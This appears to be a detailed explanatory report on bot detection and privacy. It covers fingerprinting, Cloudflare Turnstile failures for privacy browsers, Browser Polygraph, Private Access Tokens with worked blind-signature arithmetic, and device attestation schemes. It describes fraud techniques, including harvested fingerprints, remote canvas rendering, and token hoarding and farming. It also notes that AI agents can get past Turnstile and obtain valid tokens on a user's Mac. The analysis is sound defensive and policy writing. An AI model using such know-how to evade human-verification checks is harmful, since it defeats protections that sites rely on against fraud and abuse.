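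Venugopalan and colleagues could be more certain which requests came from bots because they bought the bot traffic themselves. In late 2023, they paid 20 services to send "realistic" visits to a test site with two commercial detectors. DataDome caught 55% of the 507,080 requests and BotD caught 47%. Many of the bots' fingerprints described impossible devices, such as an iPhone with 32 processor cores. When the researchers added rules against such combinations, detection rose to 77% for DataDome and 71% for BotD, but the rules also flagged about 3% of requests from real users.

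Attackers can avoid these contradictions by using real fingerprints. Vastel's report for Castle, *Fingerprint harvesting in the bot ecosystem* (2026), found bot developers willing to pay up to $5 for 1,000 of them. Genesis Marketplace, which the FBI shut down in 2023, sold stolen login details together with the victim's browser fingerprint and an extension that reproduced it. One report counted about 323,000 such profiles for sale. Bablosoft's tool PerfectCanvas has a remote machine draw the canvas image, then inserts the result into the bot's browser.

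Vastel also examined 678 websites connected with bots or fraud and found fingerprinting scripts on 12.5% of them. Many of those scripts were for analytics or security, so the share of sites harvesting fingerprints was lower.

A harvested fingerprint is complete and consistent, so a detector that checks only for gaps and contradictions will admit it while rejecting a Tor user. Vastel recommends treating everything the browser reports as untrusted and combining it with behaviour and network data. Vastel also notes that ad blockers and anti-fingerprinting browsers make it harder for criminals to collect clean fingerprints, so websites that block people using these tools discourage a defence against fraud.

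### Can detection leave privacy tools alone?

Venugopalan and colleagues argue that bot detection and privacy tools can coexist. Changing even one value makes it harder for a tracker to link someone's visits, but a bot that changes one value gains little if another still shows that it is a bot. A detector could therefore focus on the values that bots need to fake, such as the type of device, and ignore the ones that privacy browsers change.

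The researchers' own rules flagged no requests from Safari or from Chrome with either of two popular ad blockers. Brave's altered values were consistent within each request, but Brave kept its cookies while changing its memory and processor values, so some requests seemed to come from a device whose hardware had changed. The rules flagged every request from Tor Browser because its time zone didn't match the location of its IP address.

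To help people mistaken for bots, Venugopalan and colleagues suggest showing a CAPTCHA instead of blocking them, and storing the result in a cookie so they don't have to repeat it. This would help Brave users who keep their cookies. Tor Browser deletes cookies when it closes, so its users would have to solve another CAPTCHA each time they reopen it. The researchers also warn that reading hardware traits that software can't change could help detectors catch more bots, but would also make people easier to track.

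### How often people are wrongly flagged

Venugopalan and colleagues tested the two commercial detectors on 300 requests from computers, a tablet and a phone. DataDome wrongly flagged 41% of the requests from Brave and all of those from Tor Browser. BotD flagged neither browser, but it had caught fewer of the purchased bots.

DataDome advertised a false-positive rate of 0.01%. If Brave accounts for 1% of human visits and DataDome flags 41% of those, Brave alone would bring the overall rate to 0.41%, 41 times the advertised figure. The test is too small to show that DataDome makes this many mistakes on real websites. DataDome began flagging Brave only after about ten requests from each device, so the repeated visits may have contributed, and Brave's changing values may have too.

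Mozilla has data from many more people. Firefox can record how often users encounter CAPTCHAs from five providers and which privacy settings they use, so Mozilla can check whether a new protection makes CAPTCHAs more frequent. According to Mozilla's *Firefox's CAPTCHA Detection*, people with standard settings passed 98.7% of the Cloudflare Turnstile checks they completed. They interacted with Turnstile on 2.1% of pages, so they failed a check on roughly one page in 3,700.

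Mozilla doesn't give separate figures for hardened settings, and lists the difference between Firefox's Standard and Strict modes as an open question. But when its engineers needed to make DataDome's puzzle appear reliably while developing the system, the only method that had worked was connecting through Tor with resistFingerprinting turned on.

### The Cloudflare verification loops

Cloudflare's checks have sometimes trapped people in a loop, repeatedly testing and failing their browser. Catanzaro (2022), in *[GTK] Cannot load etf.com, blocked by Cloudflare*, reported leaving a test version of the Linux browser Epiphany on one of these pages for more than ten minutes. Epiphany uses WebKitGTK, a Linux version of Safari's engine.

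Firefox users ran into a similar problem in 2024. In *privacy.resistFingerprint breaks Cloudflare Verification*, dundir told Mozilla that turning on resistFingerprinting caused endless loops on several sites, including Cloudflare's own forum. Extensions that blocked or faked canvas and graphics data had the same effect. Mozilla staff couldn't reproduce the fault on three computers. dundir later found that the checks worked again with the setting still on, and credited a fix by Cloudflare. Mozilla closed the report without finding the cause.

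Users of the small browser Pale Moon report recurring Cloudflare verification loops. An April 2026 post in the browser's forum thread *Cloudflare Verification Loop issues* says the loops return whenever Cloudflare updates its fingerprinting.

The best-known dispute began on 30 May 2026 with hacktivis.me's *Cloudflare Turnstile requiring fingerprintable WebGL* (2026). Its author, lanodan, develops BadWolf, a small browser that also uses WebKitGTK. Websites can use WebGL, the browser feature that draws 3D graphics, to learn the name of a visitor's graphics card. Turnstile had been looping in BadWolf for about a week, and its test page reported that the browser was giving false WebGL information. According to Turnstile's explanation, tools that block or randomise fingerprinting make a browser "look like a bot trying to hide its identity". The explanation advised users to allow fingerprinting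 temporarily.

lanodan concluded that Cloudflare had banned every WebKitGTK browser and that tracking was the only possible reason to ask for WebGL data. The first claim may be right, but lanodan tested only one such browser. The second ignores the use of graphics data against forged browsers, though people outside Cloudflare can't easily check what else it does with the data.

Other people's experiences showed that Turnstile didn't reject everyone who hid this information:

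- lanodan's own copy of Firefox passed with resistFingerprinting on, although the test page noticed the randomised canvas.
- In HypnoticOcelot's thread *Cloudflare Turnstile requiring fingerprintable WebGL* on the forum Hacker News, one person passed using Firefox with resistFingerprinting on, WebGL off and a VPN. Another failed with resistFingerprinting on an Android phone, but passed with a milder Firefox setting.
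- In the Privacy Guides forum's *Cloudflare Turnstile requiring fingerprintable WebGL*, a user reported that Mullvad Browser, which shares Tor Browser's protections, passed without any changes. Another noted that Turnstile still detected its false graphics data.

These reports are anecdotes, but they suggest that Turnstile weighs WebGL along with other signals and may make allowances for well-known privacy browsers. BadWolf has few users and an unusual combination of engine and operating system, so it would gain little from such allowances.

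The dispute was also about browser defaults. lanodan criticised Mozilla for leaving resistFingerprinting off even in Firefox's Strict mode. A user in HypnoticOcelot's thread defended the decision because they had nearly missed several appointments when resistFingerprinting made scheduling websites show the wrong time.

The year before, Cloudflare had acknowledged in *Announcing the Cloudflare Browser Developer Program* (2025) that unusual browsers can fail its checks even though they are "not bad or malicious". Chrome, Safari, Firefox, Opera and Edge made up 94% of the browsers it tested, and more than 100 others made up the rest. Cloudflare argued that rules designed only for the major browsers would exclude legitimate users, while looser rules would make abuse easier.

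The programme gives browser developers a direct contact at Cloudflare and early notice of changes, but they have to sign an agreement to join. A commenter in HypnoticOcelot's thread said that the maintainer of Cromite, a privacy-focused Android browser with persistent Turnstile problems, had refused to join because the programme required a non-disclosure agreement.

Cloudflare's *Supported browsers*, updated in August 2026, still lists support for heavily modified browser engines as limited. It warns that canvas blockers, fingerprinting protection and VPN extensions can interfere with Cloudflare's checks, and suggests temporarily disabling extensions if a check keeps failing.

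### How a low error rate can hide the harm

A detector can have a low overall error rate even when it works badly for privacy browsers. Suppose a site gets 100,000 human visits, 3,000 of them from hardened browsers, and its detector wrongly flags 0.1% of ordinary visits and 10% of visits from hardened browsers.

| Hypothetical visits | Number | Wrongly flagged | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary browsers | 97,000 | 97 | 0.1% |
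| Hardened browsers | 3,000 | 300 | 10% |
| All human visits | 100,000 | 397 | 0.4% |

The detector admits 99.6% of human visits, but hardened browsers make up only 3% of those visits and receive about three quarters of the wrongful blocks. Eliminating every error on ordinary browsers would only lower the overall rate of wrongful blocks from 0.4% to 0.3%.

A test as small as the one by Wang and colleagues would probably miss the problem, because a random sample of 56 visitors would contain only one or two hardened browsers on average.

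The same people may also be blocked repeatedly. If someone with a hardened browser visited 20 sites a day that all used this detector, they would be flagged twice a day on average, while someone with an ordinary browser would be flagged about once every 50 days. But a detector that rejects a particular set-up will probably keep rejecting it, so an average of 10% could mean that one in ten hardened browsers is always blocked and the rest work normally.

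### Browser Polygraph

A site can look for forged browsers without collecting enough data to recognise individual visitors. *Browser Polygraph* (Kalantari, Zaeifi and colleagues, 2024) describes a system designed to do this for a large, unnamed financial company. It targets "fraud browsers", which let a criminal imitate a victim's browser while logging in to the victim's account. Many of these change the browser name and version they report but keep the same engine.

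Browser Polygraph tests whether a browser's stated version matches its engine. It reads 28 values, of which 22 are counts of the properties of JavaScript's built-in objects and six record whether a particular feature exists. These values change as browser makers add and remove features, but they are mostly the same for everyone using the same version. A count might therefore show that a visitor uses a recent version of Chrome, but not which of its millions of users they are.

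The researchers used a clustering algorithm to sort browsers with similar values into 11 groups. Chrome 110 to 113 fell into one group, for example, and Chrome 59 to 68 into another. If a visitor's values and stated browser version belong to different groups, the system gives the visitor a risk score. The score is 20 if no browser in the group matching its values shares the stated browser's maker. Otherwise, it is the gap between the stated version and the nearest version in that group, divided by four and rounded down. A browser identified as Chrome 112 but with the values of Chrome 61 would score (112 − 68)/4 = 11.

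Over four and a half months in 2023, the system flagged 897 of about 205,000 logged-in sessions. The company linked 2% of the flagged sessions to an account takeover within 72 hours, compared with 0.43% of all sessions. Among sessions with a risk score above four, the share was 5.83%. In a separate test of four fraud browsers, the system caught between 67% and 84% of the false profiles.

The check protected privacy much better than ordinary fingerprinting. Only 0.3% of the fingerprints were unique, compared with 33.6% in an earlier study of detailed fingerprints, and 95.6% belonged to anonymity sets of more than 50. The check took only six milliseconds and one kilobyte of data per visitor.

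But Browser Polygraph flagged only about one in 50 of the sessions linked to takeovers, or about 18 (2% of the 897 sessions it flagged) out of about 880 (0.43% of all 205,000 sessions). It can't detect criminals who use an ordinary browser or a fraud browser that reproduces the right engine. About 98% of the sessions it flagged had no known link to a takeover, so a flag is a reason for further checks but a poor reason to block someone. The groups also go out of date, and changes in Firefox 119 forced the researchers to retrain the model after about three and a half months.

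With some privacy tools, a browser's stated identity still looks false in this kind of test. Brave gave the same name and version as Chrome 111 but had different property counts, and Tor Browser differed from the version of Firefox it claimed to be. Even DuckDuckGo's privacy extension for Chrome changed one of the counts. Kalantari and colleagues removed the values that privacy settings affected most, and left Tor Browser and mobile browsers out of the system. They don't report how often the system flagged people using Brave or a hardened version of Firefox.

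## How do Private Access Tokens work, and what do they prove?

Private Access Tokens (PATs) let an Apple device show a website that it has passed Apple's checks, without revealing which device it is or who owns it. A site that accepts the token can skip a CAPTCHA and has less reason to fingerprint the browser. Apple checks only the device and the account signed in to it, so an AI agent using Safari on someone's Mac should be able to present the same kind of token as the owner.

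### Privacy Pass and its four roles

Apple built PATs on Privacy Pass, a protocol that Mozilla dates to 2018, though Cloudflare had announced support for it in November 2017. It was first meant to spare Tor users from solving repeated Cloudflare CAPTCHAs. Because Tor users share IP addresses and lose their cookies after each session, Cloudflare couldn't remember who had already solved one. With Privacy Pass, people got a batch of tokens for solving one CAPTCHA, and their browser used them one at a time on later visits. Cloudflare could tell that it had signed a token but couldn't tell whom it had signed it for.

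The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, published the current version of the Privacy Pass protocol in three documents in June 2024. RFC 9576, *The Privacy Pass Architecture* (Davidson, Iyengar and Wood, 2024), defines the roles and the privacy goals. RFC 9577, *The Privacy Pass HTTP Authentication Scheme* (Pauly, Valdez and Wood, 2024), covers how a site asks for a token and how a browser presents one. RFC 9578, *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocols* (Celi, Davidson and colleagues, 2024), covers the cryptography.

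The protocol has four roles. The *client* is the browser or app that wants access. The *attester* checks something about the client, the *issuer* signs tokens for clients that pass, and the *origin* is the website that accepts the tokens. One company can play several roles, and in the first version Cloudflare was attester, issuer and origin. The check can be a CAPTCHA, a paid account or a test of the device's hardware. As Educated Guesswork's *Private Access Tokens, also not great* points out, a token shows only that the client satisfied the attester, so its meaning depends on what the attester checked.

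Apple is the attester in PATs. Pauly (2022) presented the system in *Replace CAPTCHAs with Private Access Tokens* at Apple's developer conference that June, two years before the IETF finished the standard. The first issuers were Cloudflare and Fastly, which both deliver web pages for other companies.

### One token from challenge to redemption

Suppose Ana opens a newspaper's sign-in page in Safari on her iPhone.

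1. The newspaper's server replies with a challenge, which names an issuer that the newspaper trusts. The challenge can also name the newspaper and include a random value that ties the token to this particular visit.
2. The iPhone prepares a token request, disguises it with a random number (this is called blinding) and sends it to Apple. Apple checks certificates stored in the phone's Secure Enclave, a protected part of its hardware, and confirms that Ana's Apple Account is in good standing.
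3. Apple passes the blinded request to the issuer, which signs it and sends it back.
4. The iPhone removes the blinding and asks for the page again, this time attaching the finished token. The newspaper checks the signature with the issuer's public key and makes sure nobody has used the token before.

| Step | The newspaper learns | Apple learns | The issuer learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenge | Ana's IP address and whatever else her browser reveals | Nothing | Nothing |
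| Attestation | Nothing new | Her device, her account, the time and the issuer's name | Nothing |
| Signing | Nothing new | That the issuer replied | That Apple approved a device |
| Redemption | That the token is valid | Nothing new | Nothing new |

Ana does nothing during this process. In Pauly's demonstration, the *Financial Times* website showed a CAPTCHA to a phone running iOS 15 and let a phone running iOS 16 in without one.

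If an issuer worked with only one newspaper, Apple could guess which site Ana was visiting, so Pauly said that each issuer must work with at least hundreds of servers. Apple's support page for the feature, *About Automatic Verification*, says that Apple never learns which site or app the user is signing in to.

On many sites, one company has two of the roles in the table. Tatoris and Guerreiro, in *Private Access Tokens*, explain that Cloudflare sends the challenge and checks the token for its customers, and is also the issuer. They also wrote that the device maker doesn't know the user's IP address. This is hard to reconcile with the standard, in which Davidson and colleagues list IP addresses among the things an attester may see.

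### How an issuer signs a number it can't see

Blind signatures keep the issuer from recognising a token it signed. The cryptographer Chaum introduced them for untraceable payments, according to *RSA Blind Signatures* (Denis, Jacobs and Wood, 2023).

In RSA, a widely used signature system, the signer publishes two numbers, *n* and *e*, and keeps a third, *d*, secret. To sign a message *m*, the signer computes *m*^*d* mod *n*, the remainder after dividing *m*^*d* by *n*. Anyone can check the signature by raising it to the power *e* mod *n*, which gives back *m*.

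Take *n* = 3233, *e* = 17 and *d* = 2753, and let 65 stand for the contents of Ana's token.

1. Ana's phone picks a secret blinding factor, 7. It computes 65 × 7^17 mod 3233 = 2034 and sends 2034.
2. The issuer computes 2034^2753 mod 3233 = 883 and returns 883.
3. The phone divides out the 7. In this arithmetic, that means multiplying by 462, because 7 × 462 = 3234, which leaves a remainder of 1. The result is 883 × 462 mod 3233 = 588.
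4. The newspaper receives 65 and 588, and checks that 588^17 mod 3233 = 65.

The method works because signing the blinded message gives (*m* × *r*^*e*)^*d* = *m*^*d* × *r*, where *m* is the original message and *r* is the blinding factor. Dividing by *r* leaves *m*^*d*, the same signature the issuer would have produced by signing *m* directly.

The issuer's records contain 2034 and 883, but Ana's token contains 65 and 588, so the issuer can't link them by matching numbers. It can't link them by working backwards either. Suppose the issuer also received 114 from another phone and returned 2647. A phone that blinded 65 with a factor of 10 would have sent 114 and turned 2647 into 588, so Ana's token fits both requests equally well. Some blinding factor would make it fit every other request in the records too, and Ana's phone never reveals the one it used.

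More computing power wouldn't help the issuer trace tokens. Davidson and colleagues require this secrecy to hold even if someone breaks the underlying cryptography. A person who broke RSA could forge new tokens but still couldn't trace old ones.

Real tokens use 2048-bit keys, so *n* has 617 digits. Real clients also encode the message before blinding it, which fixes a flaw in the toy version. There, anyone could choose 588 first, use the public key to compute 65, and present the pair as a valid token without contacting the issuer. A real client combines a random 32-byte number, a hash of the site's challenge and an identifier for the issuer's key, then hashes and pads the result using a method called PSS. The documentation for *RSABlindSignatureClient*, part of the Bouncy Castle cryptography library, gives the same blinding formula as the example above but applies it to this encoded message.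 A forger who starts with a random signature has practically no chance of computing a correctly encoded message from it.

### A person, an agent and the same token

A basic Privacy Pass token conveys only whether it is valid, a single bit of information, according to IETF's *Issuance Protocols Public Metadata* (2026). A valid Private Access Token shows that a genuine Apple device requested it, that the account on the device was in good standing, and that the device had not exceeded any limit Apple applied.

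Apple has said little about the limit. Pauly said that the attester can limit requests in order to recognise devices that are compromised or used in a farm. Mozilla describes PATs as a limited batch that Apple renews. Neither gives a number. In September 2022, a developer wrote on the forum page for Apple's *Replace CAPTCHAs with Private Access Tokens* that iOS 16 seemed to supply only one token a minute and asked if this was intentional, but nobody replied.

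Pauly argued that people using Apple devices have already done several things that are hard for a bot to imitate, such as unlocking the device with their face or fingerprint and opening an app signed by its developer. But those actions may have happened hours before the visit. The phone doesn't scan Ana's face when the newspaper asks for a token, and an app's signature stays valid no matter who or what is operating the app. An app must be in the foreground to get a token, but that doesn't show that anyone is looking at it.

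Suppose Ana asks an agent that controls her Mac's pointer and keyboard to buy a concert ticket. The agent opens the ticket seller's site in Safari, the site sends a challenge, and Safari requests a token as usual. The Mac's certificates are genuine, Ana's account is in good standing, and one ticket purchase is unlikely to exceed a limit, so the seller receives a valid token. Pauly doesn't mention any check for automation. The attester might notice an unusual number of requests, but an agent running errands for one person needn't make many.

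If Ana buys the ticket herself in Chrome on a Mac, she gets no token. Educated Guesswork explains that Apple offers PATs only through its own networking software, which Chrome and Firefox don't use on a Mac. PATs do work in both on iPhones, because Apple has required the browsers to use its engine, WebKit. Agents that run in Chrome or another Chromium browser on a Mac can't use PATs either, but a developer could build an agent on WebKit, which answers challenges automatically.

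A cloud agent on an ordinary Linux server has no Apple hardware to attest. When the ticket seller's page requests a token, the request fails, and the site gives the agent the same check it gives other visitors without a token. That check may not stop the agent, since most of the agents that Fayolle and colleagues tested got past Cloudflare's Turnstile. The agent's operator could also rent Macs in a data centre and sign each one in to an Apple Account.

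| Visitor | Valid token? | Person present? |
|---|---|---|
| Ana in Safari on her Mac | Yes | Yes |
| Ana's agent in Safari on her Mac | Yes | No |
| Ana in Chrome on her Mac | No | Yes |
| A cloud agent on a Linux server | No | No |

A site that treated the token as proof of a human would be wrong about two of these four visitors.

### What the companies could still piece together

Mozilla says that PATs are private only if Apple and the issuer don't collude, because together they could track users. Educated Guesswork says that the cryptography would still protect users even if one company were the attester, issuer and origin.

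Blinding prevents anyone from matching a token to a request by comparing the numbers, even if all the companies share their records. But those records also contain times and IP addresses, which could still link the two. Davidson and colleagues say that if one company plays all three roles, it should not use a check that identifies the user, such as an account login. They say it must also separate the signing of tokens from their use, either by time or by an anonymising connection. Apple's check involves an account, so users depend on Apple not sharing its records. The standard assumes that separate companies won't collude, but leaves it to others to enforce this.

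Timing is the most obvious way to link the records. If a phone fetches a token only when a site asks for one, the request reaches Apple moments before the token reaches the site. Suppose an issuer signs 1,000 tokens a second and the exchange takes 0.3 seconds. About 300 devices could then have requested any given token. But if Ana is logged in, the newspaper knows when the same reader returns, and her second visit yields another group of about 300. If 100 million devices use the system equally often, the chance that any device other than Ana's appears in both groups is about one in 1,000. Apple and the newspaper could therefore identify her iPhone from two visits without breaking any cryptography.

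Pauly and colleagues suggest that a device can make this harder by fetching tokens in advance or waiting before it uses them. They also advise browsers to discard tokens tied to an earlier visit when the user clears their cookies, since a site could otherwise use the leftover tokens to recognise a returning visitor.

The newspaper can still track Ana without Apple's help. Fastly's *Private Access Tokens* acknowledges that a website can follow visitors by IP address, and suggests hiding the address with a service such as Apple's Private Relay. Cookies and browser fingerprints also work as before.

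An issuer could also cheat by signing different people's tokens with different keys. With 1,024 keys, each token would reveal ten bits about its holder, even if the signatures were perfectly blind. Davidson and colleagues recommend that clients check that everyone receives the same key. As a further precaution, a token request includes only the last eight bits of the key's identifier, which are too few to single out one user among millions.

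A token issued honestly reveals little by itself. Safari's share of browsers was about 20% in 2023, according to HTTP Toolkit's *Apple already shipped attestation on the web, and we barely noticed*, so learning that someone uses Safari gives a site about 2.3 bits of information, which the browser's headers already reveal. A missing token could reveal more, because Apple turns the feature on by default and people who switch it off may be rare. If 2% of Safari visitors to a site had no token, its absence would reveal another 5.6 bits about each of them.

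### Hoarding and farming

Fetching tokens early improves privacy but makes them easier to trade. A token contains nothing that ties it to the device that requested it, so many devices can collect tokens and give them to one machine to spend. Davidson and colleagues call this a hoarding attack. If 1,000 phones each collected 50 tokens a day, one server could make 50,000 visits a day that appear to come from approved devices.

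A site can prevent stockpiling by putting a fresh random value in every challenge, because a device can then get a matching token only after the site has asked for it. This brings back the timing problem, since each token is again signed and used moments apart. Sites that want both privacy and protection from stockpiling have to compromise, for example by accepting tokens only for a few hours. An issuer that also runs the site can look for signs of stockpiling, such as tokens that are requested from all over the world but used from a single network.

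A dishonest website can also take tokens from its own visitors. It copies a challenge from the site it wants to attack, passes it to a visitor's browser and uses the token that comes back. Pauly and colleagues warn that this works if the challenge names no site and contains no fresh value. If the challenge names a site, browsers reject it when it comes from any other site.

An attacker can farm tokens without such tricks by buying real devices, giving each one an account and having them visit the target. The cost per token depends on Apple's unpublished limit. A second-hand iPhone bought for $100 and allowed one token a minute could collect 525,600 in a year, or more than 5,000 per dollar before electricity. If Apple allowed only 50 a day, the phone would collect 18,250, at about half a cent each.

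Protection also depends on how many attempts the abuse requires. At 50 tokens per phone per day, someone trying ten million stolen passwords would need 1,000 phones for 200 days. A ticket reseller who wanted 1,000 seats could get enough tokens from 20 phones in one day.

A strict limit can also hurt honest users. Pauly and colleagues point out that a malicious site could send repeated challenges until a visitor's device ran out of tokens, and they advise browsers to restrict how many a site can obtain. Issued tokens also can't be cancelled, Cloudflare notes, so a client that receives 100 and starts misbehaving after the first or second session can still use the rest.

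### How much websites use the tokens

Support spread quickly because most sites didn't have to do anything. Tatoris and Guerreiro wrote in 2022 that Cloudflare's Managed Challenge, which chooses the check each visitor gets, would request tokens automatically, and that more than 65% of Cloudflare's customers already used it. That September, MacRumors expected Cloudflare's Turnstile to extend the tokens to many other sites, since it was free even to websites that weren't Cloudflare customers (*iOS 16 Feature for Bypassing CAPTCHAs Will Soon Work With Many More*, 2022). Other suppliers also support PATs. OpenResty's *Private Access Tokens* describes a firewall that lets site owners request a token and choose a CAPTCHA or another check for visitors who don't have one.

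Having a token now makes less difference than Cloudflare first suggested. In the launch announcement, Tatoris and Guerreiro predicted that PATs would eliminate "nearly 100%" of Cloudflare's CAPTCHAs for people with supported devices. Cloudflare's *Private Access Tokens (PAT)*, updated in August 2026, describes the token as one of several signals. A visitor who has one still sees the challenge page but goes through fewer steps, most of which are invisible anyway. Visitors without a token get the standard challenge.

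Apple and the standard both discourage sites from depending on tokens. Apple's *Challenge* (2022) tells developers to make sure people without tokens can still use the site. Pauly and colleagues say that browsers can ignore some challenges at random, so sites have to keep working for visitors who don't answer. HTTP Toolkit doubts that such measures would survive commercial pressure, and argues that Safari's small market share is what prevents sites from turning everyone else away.

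Depending on tokens is risky for developers as well. In artur1986's *Problem with Private Access Token (PAT)*, an app developer reported that iPhones had stopped answering challenges on 3 October, which disabled an important feature for all the app's users for almost two months. The app relied on a demonstration issuer run by Fastly, so other sites may not have been affected. After the tokens began working again, Apple's support engineer declined to explain the cause.

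Published figures don't show how many CAPTCHAs PATs have replaced. Cloudflare said in April 2026 that it handled billions of Privacy Pass tokens a day, but mainly for privacy relays, where a token shows that someone is entitled to use the service. Tatoris and Guerreiro mention a 91% cut in Cloudflare's use of CAPTCHAs, but Managed Challenge achieved that before PATs existed. On abuse, Mozilla writes that PATs have shown rate limits to be an effective tool for websites, but it gives no measurements.

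## What happens when access depends on an approved device?

A website that admits only approved devices makes bots more expensive to run, but it also shuts out people whose phone, operating system or browser isn't on the list. The site can offer those people another way in, such as a puzzle, but bots can use that route too. Google has twice tried to bring device checks to the web. It dropped the first attempt, Web Environment Integrity, in 2023 after public opposition. The second, a reCAPTCHA check in which visitors who seem suspicious scan a code with a phone, was still a preview in August 2026.

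### From a built-in key to a signed statement

*Device attestation* is a signed statement about a device and the software on it. According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, the statement comes from a separate security chip or a walled-off part of the main processor, which the device's owner can't modify or override. For example, Ana's bank might use attestation to check whether her Android phone runs unmodified software.

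1. At the factory, the manufacturer stores a private key in the phone's protected hardware and signs a certificate for it.
2. Whenever the phone starts, its start-up code checks the operating system's signature, and the protected hardware records the result.
3. The bank's server sends a random number. The hardware signs a statement containing that number and the recorded result.
4. The bank checks the signature, follows the certificates back to a company it trusts, and decides whether to accept the software.

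The random number stops anyone from reusing an old statement. If Ana installs a different operating system, the statement will show that, and she can't edit it without invalidating the signature.

Whether anyone can trace a statement to Ana's phone depends on which key signs it.

| Design | Who can link a statement to one device? |
|---|---|
| The device always signs with its own built-in key | Everyone who receives its statements |
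| A server certifies a temporary key after checking the built-in one | The server's operator, if it keeps records |
| Thousands of devices share one key | Nobody, from the signature alone |
| A company's server examines the device and signs a verdict | The company |
| One company checks the device and another signs blindly, as with Private Access Tokens | The companies and the site, if they pool their records |
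| The device makes a group signature, which shows only that some genuine device signed | Nobody, from the signature alone |

Many PCs can use temporary keys. A commenter in the forum thread *Google broke reCAPTCHA for de-googled Android users* warns that if Google's server logged which built-in key led to which temporary key, Google could easily trace a statement to a device.

Sharing a key among many phones makes each owner harder to identify, but it also makes the key hard to revoke. If 100,000 of the world's three billion Android phones shared a key, using it would reveal only about 15 bits of identifying information about the owner. But if a criminal extracted the key from one phone, Google would have to either keep trusting the criminal or reject the other 99,999 phones.

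### Play Integrity and App Attest

Phone apps already use attestation widely. Google's system is Play Integrity, and Apple's equivalent is App Attest. Play Integrity replaced SafetyNet. Consumer Rights Wiki's *Google Play Integrity locks out alternative operating systems* (2026) dates SafetyNet's final shutdown to January 2025.

| | Play Integrity | App Attest |
|---|---|---|
| How it works | Google's servers assess the phone and sign a verdict | Apple certifies a key in the device, and the app signs later requests with it |
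| What the developer learns | How far Google trusts the device, whether the app is genuine, and whether the user got it from Google Play | That a genuine copy of the app holds the key |
| Does it need a hardware check? | For the strongest verdict, and increasingly for the middle one | Yes |
| What the company sees | Each request for a verdict | The certification, but not each later request |

Apple therefore learns less from App Attest about how often someone uses an app. But the key stays the same until the user reinstalls the app, so the developer can link all the requests from one installation.

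The developers of GrapheneOS, a privacy-focused version of Android, are among the strongest critics of both systems. In *reCAPTCHA Mobile Verification is bringing the Play Integrity API to desktops*, GrapheneOS (2026) says that Play Integrity rejects its system but accepts phones that have gone ten years without security patches. Google's strongest verdict now requires a recent update on newer versions of Android, but app developers can accept a weaker one. GrapheneOS says that people can fake the middle verdict, although Google detects this when many people do it, and that faking the strongest requires keys leaked from protected hardware.

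GrapheneOS can't fix its exclusion by improving its software because Google signs the verdicts. GrapheneOS explained in a comment on the Linux news site LWN that app developers can instead read Android's hardware attestation directly and choose which operating systems to trust. The financial apps Yuh and Swissquote accept GrapheneOS this way, but Google Wallet does not. Keverenge (2026) reports in *GrapheneOS calls out Google over the shortage of Google Wallet alternatives* that users in North America, about 35% of the total, have the hardest time finding another way to pay by phone.

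### Web Environment Integrity

In April 2023, four Google engineers proposed giving websites a similar check through the browser (Wiser, Benko and colleagues, 2023, *Web Environment Integrity Explainer*). They wanted it to show advertisers that people were seeing their ads, expose fake activity on social networks, catch cheats in online games and detect password guessing. They also hoped to improve privacy, because sites already fingerprinted visitors for these purposes and a short signed verdict would reveal much less.

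Under Web Environment Integrity (WEI), a page would request a token from an attester, usually the maker of the operating system. The token would name the attester, such as Google Play, and give its verdict on whether the device was trustworthy. It would also include a hash of the visitor's request, so an attacker couldn't attach the token to a different request. WEI's engineers ruled out including a unique device identifier, but they hadn't decided whether to include the browser's name or a way to limit requests from each device.

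Wiser and colleagues considered copying Private Access Tokens, but the tokens hide so much that websites can't tell the attester which verdicts were wrong. The researchers wanted to be able to inspect a limited number of attestations while still preventing large-scale tracking.

In May, *Intent to Prototype* (Wiser, 2023) announced plans to build the feature for Android. Google's Rick Byers replied that even with a fully attested device, someone could plug in a bot-controlled monitor, keyboard and mouse and have AI imitate a person. He also asked what would happen to anyone who wanted to build a new browser.

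Educated Guesswork's *The endpoint of Web Environment Integrity is a closed Web* argues that confirming only that a device is approved would achieve little, because an attacker could buy one approved device and use it to produce tokens for any number of bots. Limiting the tokens each device could produce would force the attacker to buy more devices, but it wouldn't catch someone cheating at a game, because a cheater doesn't need many tokens. To catch cheaters, the site would have to know which browser was running and that the player hadn't modified it.

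This made browser extensions a central issue. Wiser and colleagues said people could keep using them, but a site can't rely on a browser to behave a certain way if its user can change it. Educated Guesswork predicted that advertising would give sites a strong financial motive to demand browsers without ad blockers. Chris Palmer, who had recently left the Chrome team, wrote in the same discussion that publishers would start rejecting browsers that supported extensions, and urged Google to retract the proposal. EFF's *WEI? I'm a frayed knot* predicted that some sites would block everyone without an "approved" operating system and browser.

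To keep sites from depending on tokens, Google's engineers had suggested a *holdback*, much like the random refusals that the Privacy Pass standard allows. For a small share of visitors to each site, the device would behave as if it didn't support WEI. The team later mentioned 5% or 10% as the share.

The holdback would also have protected bots. Suppose a site gets 100,000 visits from people with approved devices and 1,000 from bots that can't get a token. Without a holdback, the site can block every visit without a token and stop only bots. With a 10% holdback, 10,000 of the visits from people also lack tokens, so the same rule would block ten of them for every bot visit. Wiser acknowledged that bad actors could hide in the holdback and said anti-fraud companies had warned it would make WEI less valuable. Byers pointed out that bots could hide just as easily among people whose browsers didn't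 support WEI at all.

Google announced in *Increasing trust for embedded media* (November 2023) that the Chrome team was no longer considering the proposal. Google planned instead to test a narrower check for video and audio embedded in Android apps, and said it wouldn't extend the check to ordinary browsing.

### A QR code in place of a puzzle

Google launched Cloud Fraud Defense, the successor to reCAPTCHA, on 22 April 2026. Zhen (2026) wrote in *Introducing Google Cloud Fraud Defense, the next evolution of reCAPTCHA* that Google's fraud data already protected over 14 million domains and that every reCAPTCHA customer would automatically become a Fraud Defense customer. Most visitors would pass a check that ran in the background. A site could ask visitors who looked suspicious to scan a QR code with a phone to show that a person was present.

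If Ana were flagged on her laptop, she would scan the code on the screen with her phone. Google Cloud says the phone then runs the verification in its trusted execution environment, the protected part of its processor. On Android, she would press "Confirm verification" and then "Done". On an iPhone, the code opens a small app that she doesn't need to install. If she were browsing on her phone, she would press a button instead of scanning.

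To pass Google's new reCAPTCHA, an Android phone needs version 25.41.30 or later of Google Play Services. This proprietary software comes with standard Android phones but is missing from many privacy-focused versions of Android. PiunikaWeb found a similar requirement in an October 2025 copy of Google's help page, but the requirement attracted little attention until May 2026. Android Authority's *Google's next-gen reCAPTCHA system could spell trouble for de-Googled phones* (2026) then reported that phones without Play Services would fail by default. heise online's *Google's new reCAPTCHA* suggests microG, a substitute for Google's services, as a possible workaround, but microG also contacts Google's servers.

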